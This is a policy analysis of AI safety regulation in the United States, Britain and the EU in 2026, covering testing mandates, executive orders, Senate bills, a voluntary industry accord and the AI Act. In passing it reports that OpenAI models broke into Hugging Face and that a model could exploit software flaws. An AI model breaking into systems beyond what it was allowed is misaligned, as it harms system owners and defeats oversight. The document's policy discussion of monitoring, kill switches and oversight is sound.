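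Many of their reasons were local. In August, academics asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28 percent mentioned harm to the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the AI industry. Federal testing of a model's hacking skills would not reduce noise or electricity bills.

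The same researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But this was a correlation with how people intended to vote, so it can't show that data centres changed their minds. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, according to CBS News, but still voted mainly for Republicans.

Opposition to data centres has some connection with AI regulation. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI rules, 57 percent of respondents chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative included guardrails on AI. Better rules might therefore reduce the opposition. But the guardrails included job protections as well as safety requirements, so testing alone might not have the same effect.

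### What politicians can infer

A legislator in either party can probably vote for mandatory testing without angering most constituents. Support holds up when voters briefly hear about delay, red tape and government control. It could weaken in a real campaign, where opponents could repeat those objections for weeks and link them to an unpopular official.

Politicians have much less reason to think voters will punish them over a failed testing bill than over data centres. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, predicted in a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit that members would fear voters on AI more than they feared the industry's spending. That may be true of data centres, where voters showed what they wanted at the ballot box, but no federal race in 2026 offered a comparable vote on testing.

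People like the idea of stopping a model once experts have found a serious danger, so a law that let a developer ignore such a finding might disappoint them. But few polls have covered who should make the finding, how long a review should take, or what should happen when the experts are wrong, so the polls do not settle which testing law to pass. Few voters trust the administration on AI, so independent evaluators may be easier to defend than officials who answer to the White House.

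Politicians should also be careful about claiming that voters oppose federal preemption. The AI Policy Institute emphasises that only 16 percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI. But another 50 percent would let states regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation". Many of those voters might accept preemption once Congress had passed a law to replace the state rules.

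## What outside pressure changed in Washington in 2026

In 2026 the federal government expanded voluntary testing of frontier models but did not make it compulsory. Campaigners, technology executives and security officials all tried to shape the policy. Much of the reporting on their private conversations relies on unnamed sources, so changes between versions of the policy are often better evidence of who succeeded.

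### The May draft

By mid-May, officials from several agencies had spent weeks negotiating an executive order on AI and security. Under their draft, developers could choose to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Kahn reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support.

Senior officials disagreed in public about how far the government should go. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that the administration would license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

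The May draft followed Wiles. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found that both the draft and the order Trump eventually signed barred mandatory licensing. Officials had already written that clause when executives telephoned Trump on the eve of the planned May signing, so the calls did not produce it. The clause also ruled out the government approval that the Humans First letter had just requested.

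Agencies were competing over who would run the tests. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the leading role it had through CAISI, and the intelligence agencies wanted that role, according to a Washington Post story that Kahn relayed. A technology industry source complained to Axios that the draft gave a leading role to the Treasury, which had no obvious expertise in software flaws. The source also asked whether a 90-day review would stop developers from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own safety tests.

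### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May, and executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. He called off the signing a few hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, and said it could have been a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

Axios reported that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks had attended official briefings on the order earlier that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. Semafor's unnamed sources said the industry's appeal succeeded because it reached sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. If they are right, some of Hassett's staff helped stop an order much milder than the licensing he had described.

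Trump's own remarks show that he objected to the order itself. Some of the four unnamed sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony, which might explain a change of date but not his objection.

The evidence that lobbying mattered is fairly good. Several news organisations independently reported the lobbying, and Trump's stated reason, the race with China, is the one Sacks usually gives. It is less clear which of the three men mattered most, or whether Trump needed much persuading. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". The source of the day's best-known quotation, "just something doomers wanted", is also uncertain. Lennett attributes it to the people who lobbied Trump, but Axios had attributed it to an unnamed source.

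### What changed by 2 June

Twelve days later Trump signed the order in private. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences from the draft. The final order cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the secretary of commerce to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

The shorter period is the clearest success that anyone outside the government had in 2026. Industry wanted it, and Sacks praised it afterwards. But some companies had asked for 14 days, which they did not get. The Treasury also kept its leading role, and the government kept its say over which models the framework covers and which partners receive them early.

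The other change looks more like a result of the contest between agencies. The May draft addressed the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, directly. The signed order addresses him through the commerce secretary, whose department had been trying to keep its position. No campaigner or company is known to have asked for the change.

Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". That is a fair reading of the text, although the review period was cut by two-thirds, which matters to a company that releases a new model every few weeks.

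Outside critics on both sides were dissatisfied with the order. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and feared that officials would use it to extend their control over AI.

### Why the order survived

Published accounts do not explain why Trump signed in June what he had rejected in May. At least four explanations are possible, and they can be tested against the dates and the text.

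The Humans First letter is the strongest evidence that conservative campaigners had influence. In it, more than 60 of Trump's supporters called for a stricter policy, and it was in the news the week he cancelled the signing of the order. Dropping the order would have made him look as if he had sided with technology billionaires against his own movement. But agencies had been drafting the order for weeks before the letter arrived. Trump cancelled the signing despite the letter, and the version he later signed was further from its demands than the one he had rejected. The letter may have made the order harder to abandon, but no official has said so, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

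Mythos is a better explanation of why the order existed at all. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, widely noticed event that makes officials attend to a neglected problem. Such an event can open a "policy window", a short period in which change is easier than usual. For change to happen, somebody must also have a workable proposal ready, and the people with the power to adopt it must be willing to do so before other matters take their attention.

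Anthropic's announcement in April that its model could find and exploit software flaws put pressure on Washington even though no disaster had yet occurred. The administration had been hostile to AI regulation, but within weeks its agencies were drafting a testing order. They had a proposal ready because CAISI was already testing models by agreement, and the order needed only one person's approval.

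Mythos does not explain why Trump closed the window on 21 May and reopened it in June, since the model was equally alarming on both dates. The officials' own concerns probably mattered more. They wanted to see and control the most capable models whether or not anyone outside was pressing them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led much of the response to Mythos, and the White House had already objected to Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to the model. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models under export law, a step that no campaigner's letter had proposed.

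Support from OpenAI and Anthropic made signing easier, because Trump could adopt the framework without imposing it on an unwilling industry. That support cannot have been decisive, since both companies already backed the order on the day he cancelled it. OpenAI was also pursuing its aims in the states. Semafor's sources said the White House had given it approval to seek AI laws there, despite an earlier executive order that threatened states whose AI rules the administration disliked.

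Mythos and the security officials who reacted to it most likely led to the order, and the industry's lobbying most likely led to the 30-day limit. The day after the cancellation, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute predicted that pressure for action would keep building because Mythos would not be the last dangerous model. Trump signed the order eleven days later. Public opinion can't have changed much in that time, so his reversal is weak evidence about the effect of voters' views.

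### A framework that only the companies could read

The order gave the agencies until 1 August to write the working rules. On 4 August the White House brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. The White House kept the rules confidential, and smaller developers were unhappy.

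The largest developers had now influenced the length of the review and been given the rules in private. The campaigners had neither advantage. In September, 28 organisations from left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. This request was much easier to grant than mandatory testing because it required no vote in Congress, would have placed almost no burden on developers, and had the support of free-market groups. The White House does not appear to have granted it, which suggests that even a broad coalition has little influence on an administration that doesn't need its help.

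### The Senate in September

OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face was a second focusing event. Congress was away for much of the time that followed, and was still out of Washington in early September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned publicly that AI could "kill us all". That week, Chris Lehane of OpenAI urged Congress to act, writing, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it."

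The most promising proposal was a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that her sources considered it the only proposal with a chance before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it the following week. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text, whereas campaigners had no such access to the White House.

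Problems appeared within a day. Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the participants differed over how far the bill should go, and that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had publicly raised concerns. Senator Mark Warner did not endorse the bill either. He called it well-intentioned but told Reuters that much of it concerned reporting incidents after they happened, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

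Other legislators tried their own routes:

- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on 15 September.
- Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They called the summer's incidents "warning shots", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.
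- John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate on 16 September to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced models. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it because he thought Congress should understand the technology first (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

Republican leaders showed little interest in responding to the outside pressure. Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology (Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*). He also cancelled the last day of House votes before the election.

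By 29 September the Senate talks had stopped. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar both said their committee would not act before the election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the session between an election and the start of the new Congress. He cited the lack of agreement between the parties as the cause, while Punchbowl News's unnamed sources had blamed disagreements with Anthropic.

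The public was as alarmed in September as in May, and probably more so. But Congress had too many proposals and too few sitting days, and neither the president nor the speaker wanted a bill. Unlike an executive order, which needs only the president's signature, a law needs a text that both chambers will pass, and the negotiators had not even settled who would run the tests.

### Cruz's objection

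On the same day, 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, the Democratic bill for an AI Safety Board. He sought unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), and Cruz objected.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports his reasons. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

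Two of these objections are open to compromise. The draft that Anthropic circulated in October, under which only a judge could stop a model, would largely meet the first. Congress could meet the second by overriding some state laws, though the bill would then lose much of its support among consumer groups. The complaint about haste is weaker because the senator who made it had only an unpublished draft of a rival bill, but it has some basis, since Warner had asked the Senate to pass a bill so new that it had no number.

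Senators never voted on the bill, so the episode does not show whether most of them opposed it or whether Warner had the votes. A request for unanimous consent is an easy way to put an opponent on record. A Republican sponsor could fail in the same way, as Kennedy did when Rand Paul objected to his bill.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, and otherwise take up the subject in the lame-duck session. He was in effect describing how serious an event Congress would need in order to act. The Hugging Face breach had led to letters, hearings and bills, but it had killed nobody, and senators were able to leave Washington to campaign.

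### The accord

While Cruz was objecting, Trump was having lunch at the White House with the heads of the largest AI companies. Later that day six of them signed the voluntary accord. It has four parts, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
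2. A team inside the company checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole process and sees that problems are fixed.

The accord's wording about breaking into other systems is plainly a response to the summer's incidents. Campaigners had been requesting something like the outside auditor since July, but they cannot claim the idea as theirs because Anthropic and Google had proposed outside audits in June. The accord leaves out the parts that would limit a company's discretion. The government does not appoint the auditor, there is no common testing method, and the companies will meet to write the standards themselves. Two weeks earlier, 20 organisations had told the Senate that government, not the companies, should set the standards.

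In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." When reporters asked Trump why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies signed the agreement, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been on the other side of the dispute over the May order. Both sides could accept an agreement without penalties, and opponents of legislation could cite it as an alternative. When asked about Congress, Johnson praised the companies' "statement of principles" and did not commit to a bill.

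The document that Trump and the executives signed may prove awkward for those opponents, because it says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Sacks had warned since May that voluntary commitments would become compulsory, and the president had now signed a text that expressly allows for that.

### What a mixed coalition can do

Groups with different motives can support the same measure without agreeing about anything else. A pastor who thinks the AI industry is blasphemous and a researcher who fears that hackers will misuse a model can both sign a letter asking for government tests. The breadth of such a coalition helps it attract attention and makes it hard for opponents to dismiss it as partisan. It also means that the members may disagree once someone has to write the details.

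A broad coalition is most useful for blocking a measure. In 2025 Cruz tried to discourage states from regulating AI by making federal money for AI and broadband conditional on a pause in their AI laws. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes how advocacy groups warned that states could lose access to $42 billion in broadband funds, not just the $500 million set aside for AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a weaker version but withdrew her support after the groups argued that it would still endanger her state's protections for children and artists. She then joined two Democrats, Cantwell and Ed Markey, to remove the measure.

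Blackburn, the Democrats and the advocates could oppose this clause together without agreeing on what AI law should contain. The executives who stopped Trump's signing in May had the same advantage. Campaigners for mandatory testing had the harder task in 2026 of getting a new rule adopted, and they achieved much less.

| What campaigners asked for | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
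| Government tests before release | Voluntary access for up to 30 days, under the June order |
| Government approval, or a power to block a model | Neither, although export controls had a similar effect for a time in June |
| Compulsory examination by independent evaluators | Auditors whom six companies agreed to hire |
| Binding standards set by government | Standards that the companies will write together |
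| Publication of the testing framework | Still unpublished on 10 September |

The campaigners may have had little influence even on the order in the first row, since Mythos and the security agencies explain it well without them. They more clearly helped persuade leading politicians to take the subject seriously. In mid-2025 Cruz was trying to restrain state AI laws, and by September 2026 he and the Senate's majority leader were negotiating a federal law on catastrophic risks. The incidents probably did more than the letters to bring that about. But campaigners had bills, polls and experts ready when legislators wanted them, and focusing events rarely change policy without such preparation.

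The members' aims conflict most sharply over state laws. Cruz will not accept federal standards that leave state rules untouched, and OpenAI also wants those rules overridden. Brad Carson and most of the consumer groups want states to be free to go further. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* quotes a source who thought a framework from Congress could pass if Trump endorsed it and "squashes some of the [Steve] Bannons of the world". On that view, Bannon, one of the best-known supporters of mandatory testing, was an obstacle to the federal law most likely to pass, though he could reasonably object that it lacked the mandatory testing he had asked for.

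They also disagree about who should hold the power. Bannon wants the government to approve models, while Kennedy's bill would have let companies control the kill switch to keep federal officials out. Free-market groups would help expose a secret government framework but wouldn't help create a mandatory one. Any bill strong enough for Bannon or the Future of Life Institute will lose those groups' support, and a bill that keeps it will probably only require disclosure.

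They also disagree about timing. Warner described his bill as "pared down" and wanted to settle safety before workforce and liability questions. Populists on the right and unions on the left want to regulate AI in large part because of jobs. They might support a narrow testing law as a first step, or they might fear that Congress would pass it and then do nothing more.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. On 19 November, Representatives George Whitesides (D-California), Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first new institution to follow the election. It will endorse bills, help draft new ones and arrange briefings for members after serious AI incidents. A caucus is an informal group, so it cannot send a bill to the floor or compel a company to testify.

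Press reports counted 26 members in the new AI safety caucus, seven of them Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, called that a notable number given the White House's opposition to regulation. Representative George Whitesides' announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), lists the three co-chairs separately, which brings the total to 29 members, eight of them Republicans.

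The caucus's members hold most of the conflicting positions described above. They include Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, Josh Gottheimer, who wants NSA reviews, and Ted Lieu, who rejected Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. Whitesides said that "doing nothing and banning AI altogether" was a false choice, yet Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, is a founding member. The caucus's announcement promises "targeted guardrails" without mentioning mandatory testing, and that vagueness let all of them join. The caucus's briefings may still be useful because they would give legislators a prepared response to the next focusing event.

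According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new wording could win back Democrats such as Lieu who objected to the old one, but it would also make the bill harder for Cruz and the White House to accept.

The new majority has its own disputes over committee jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' authority, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not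 said whether he supports one.

Outside groups are adapting their demands to the new Congress. The Leadership Now Project, an organisation of business leaders, has asked for mandatory incident reports and for the government to have the power to halt deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Support from business leaders could help persuade Republicans who distrust safety campaigners.

Senate Democrats hold 56 seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills, but Hawley's and Kennedy's positions suggest that a narrow safety bill might win enough Republican votes. Trump could then sign it, as he did the June order after first rejecting it. If he vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when everyone votes. Even if all eight of the caucus's Republicans return in January and join the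 Democrats, who have 259 confirmed House seats, the override would have 267 House votes, 23 short.

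## Britain and the European Union: a testing body without a mandate, and a mandate in law

Britain and the European Union have had much the same argument as the United States, with different results. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, is much better funded than its American counterpart, but no law requires developers to give it their models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. Neither Britain nor the EU requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

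### Labour's promise of binding rules

The Labour Party won the British election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's planned laws, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year.

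The planned bill was close to mandatory testing in the strict sense. In November 2023, nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed to let governments evaluate their frontier models before deployment. The bill would have made that promise a legal duty, according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025).

The government's AI bill never appeared. Unnamed Labour sources told the Guardian in February 2025 that ministers were holding it back to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons technology committee, said her committee had asked the science minister whether American criticism of European AI rules explained the delay. A year later the law firm Lewis Silkin also suspected a "Washington effect" (Davé, 2026, *AI Report Card Update!*). The timing fits this explanation, but the Labour sources were anonymous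 and the law firm was guessing.

Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* complained that by March 2026 ministers had still produced neither a bill nor the consultation they had promised for the previous autumn. Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and has not introduced a bill either.

### ControlAI's campaign and the committees

The campaign group ControlAI began briefing British legislators about the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI in November 2024 and asked them to sign a short statement. The statement warns that such systems would endanger national and global security, and it calls on Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" (ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*). It does not mention testing or a ban, so legislators who wanted either one could sign it.

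The campaign passed 100 signatures in December 2025. By 5 May 2026 it had 125, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. That is impressive for a small organisation that relied almost entirely on cold outreach. But only about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7 percent, had signed, and a government with a Commons majority can safely ignore that many.

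ControlAI then asked for more specific measures. In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services. The amendment would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk, and let operators challenge the order in the High Court. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported it. The government rejected the idea.

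On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can displace or subvert the human authorities. This definition avoids one fault of the Sanders–Casar bill, which could outlaw current models for having a single dangerous trait. But officials could hardly prove that a model met the British definition without testing it, and the model would have to exist before they could test it. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system.

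Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the superintelligence ban, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, made a broader call on 14 September for an AI bill and a single independent oversight body with power to set codes of practice and impose sanctions. It pointed out that developers deal with UK AISI voluntarily, so regulators cannot insist on testing a model before release or stop one that poses an unacceptable risk (ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Much of the report covers other matters, such as profiling and the misuse of biometric data.

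The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to the American debate in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It listed ten gaps in British law, including no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. It also wanted controls on training and internal use.

### Why ministers have not legislated

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing in August. He said that ministers cared more about safe outcomes than about any particular mechanism, and would consider regulation if the current arrangement stopped protecting the public. UK AISI already sees almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, which he said no other country outside the United States does. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, the government also argues that having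 existing regulators regulate AI by how people use it leaves more room for innovation.

Good voluntary access suggests that a mandate would add little while every developer cooperates, and that it would burden cooperative developers little. A legal duty would matter when a developer refused to cooperate or disagreed with the testers about a model's safety. The business committee noted that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing in either case.

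Ministers may also fear losing access to American models. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said Britain's special access was partly why the government would want to stay "in lock step" with Washington. He was explaining why Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. More than 20 countries supported it by September, including Germany and Canada, but not the United States or China (Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). Jones thought Britain could sign anyway and help negotiate terms the Americans would accept.

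Burnham gave a different reason on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come before a British AI bill. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. One of the compact's four aims is to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. For now, the government is offering companies only UK AISI's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

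There is a good case for seeking international agreement first, since most frontier developers are in the United States or China and a British rule could do little about what they build there. But the G20 includes the United States, whose president has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Burnham also told the MPs that the world was "at the tipping point" and that AI that improves itself without people had come much closer in recent months (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). If he is right, a summit a year away is late. He accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before then.

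### A clause in the cyber bill

Britain may still get some compulsory powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In early September ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). The amendment they put forward on 19 October has the more modest stated purpose of helping the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

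Commentators disagree about how far it goes. In an UnHerd opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refused. Jack Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, thinks it does too little. He writes in *Cyber security* that the government could gather information when an incident resulted from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, but that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. He also reports that Onwurah wanted an example of an incident the clause would cover, and that the minister thought he might need to answer by letter.

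Smith's reading is hard to reconcile with the business committee's report, which still listed the lack of legal access to models as a gap a month after the government tabled the clause. But ministers intend to settle the details in secondary legislation, which Parliament usually scrutinises less than a bill, so the powers could be broader than their stated purpose. MPs were still debating the bill in late November.

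### What the Commission can do under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in that group. Anthropic chose the same threshold for its June framework. The developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

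The Commission's powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026.

| Article | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check that a developer complies |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code | When the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Ask the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary; a demand to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
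| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For deliberate or negligent breaches, including refusing information, access or a measure under Article 93 |

The Act phrases the Article 93 measures as requests, but the fines make them hard to refuse. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

Suppose a developer has a model that can find unknown flaws in hospital computers, like the one in the comparison of the American bills. Under the AI Act, the developer must test the model and reduce the danger, but can then release it whenever it chooses, without official approval. If the Act's scientific panel of independent experts warns the Commission about the model, officials can demand the developer's test results, examine the model themselves and ask the company to withdraw it. Officials therefore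 have compulsory access and a form of blocking power, but they would normally use both after customers already had the model.

The Act is weaker on accidents inside a laboratory. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A breach like the one at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model, could therefore fall partly outside the rules.

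A code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025 fills in some of the detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission a report on a model's risks by the time of release and, with exceptions, to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine or restriction on a general-purpose model by early December 2026. It could have requested information without saying so, and four months is a short time to complete an evaluation and a penalty case. Nobody can yet tell whether it will use its powers against a major American developer.

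Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 11 percent of model releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, compared with the United States. Since Britain has no AI act, other laws or the companies' own launch plans probably explain much of the EU figure too.

### The fight of 2023

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by its use and set strict duties for uses such as hiring or medical devices. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of the underlying models. The member states had to agree before these duties could become law.

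In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for these models. Reuters reported that they proposed codes of conduct that companies would have to adopt, with no penalties at first. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both companies argued that the law should regulate applications rather than models. Mistral said a model resembles a programming language, which can serve almost any purpose, so the company that builds a product from it should be responsible for the product's safety. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral.

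The argument has some force for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the company selling it knows who will use it. It is weaker for hacking, because a small company that builds a product from someone else's model lacks the access and staff to discover that the model can break into a power grid, while the developer has both.

Negotiators reached a compromise in December. Companies that wanted weaker rules gained a good deal from it:

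- The heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk, and Mistral's models of 2023 were far below the computing threshold.
- Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless they carry systemic risk.
- Companies can use a code of practice, which they helped to shape, to show that they comply.
- The fines for model developers started a year after the duties.

They lost on the main point. The duties are binding and apply to models as well as products, and the Commission can examine a model and fine its developer. The computing threshold gives growing companies only temporary relief, because a developer will face the full set of duties once it trains a large enough model.

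### Conditions for passing a mandate

The EU's AI Act was already close to completion when the argument over models began. Governments that disliked the model rules would have had to hold up the whole Act to stop them, and the European Parliament could refuse to pass the Act without them. British supporters of a mandate had no such bill. A British government largely controls what the Commons debates, so ministers could avoid a decision by not publishing a bill. The cyber bill has given supporters a little of the same leverage, and the government has conceded more on that bill than in response to any letter.

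Timing probably mattered as well. The EU struck its deal more than a year before Trump returned to office, while the British bill was due just as his administration was attacking European regulation. Britain also risked losing its early access to American models. The EU depended less on developers' goodwill because they did not want to leave its large market.

The European supporters of binding rules also settled for less than approval. They left routine testing to developers and kept government examination for cases that raised concern. They did not wait for a skilled testing body either, and the Commission set up its AI Office only after the negotiators had agreed on its powers. OpenAI's plan for the United States reverses that order, making testing mandatory only once CAISI has the capacity to do it. Britain shows that building the capacity first does not necessarily lead to a mandate,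 and may even give ministers a reason to say they do not need one.

Two cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered. Britain and the EU differed on all of them at once, so either timing alone or each parliament's rules alone could explain the outcomes. Opinion may also have moved since 2023. Germany argued for self-regulation then and now supports the Finnish call for mandatory testing, although signing a declaration is far easier than passing a law. If Britain passes an AI bill while Trump is still in office, American pressure will look less decisive.
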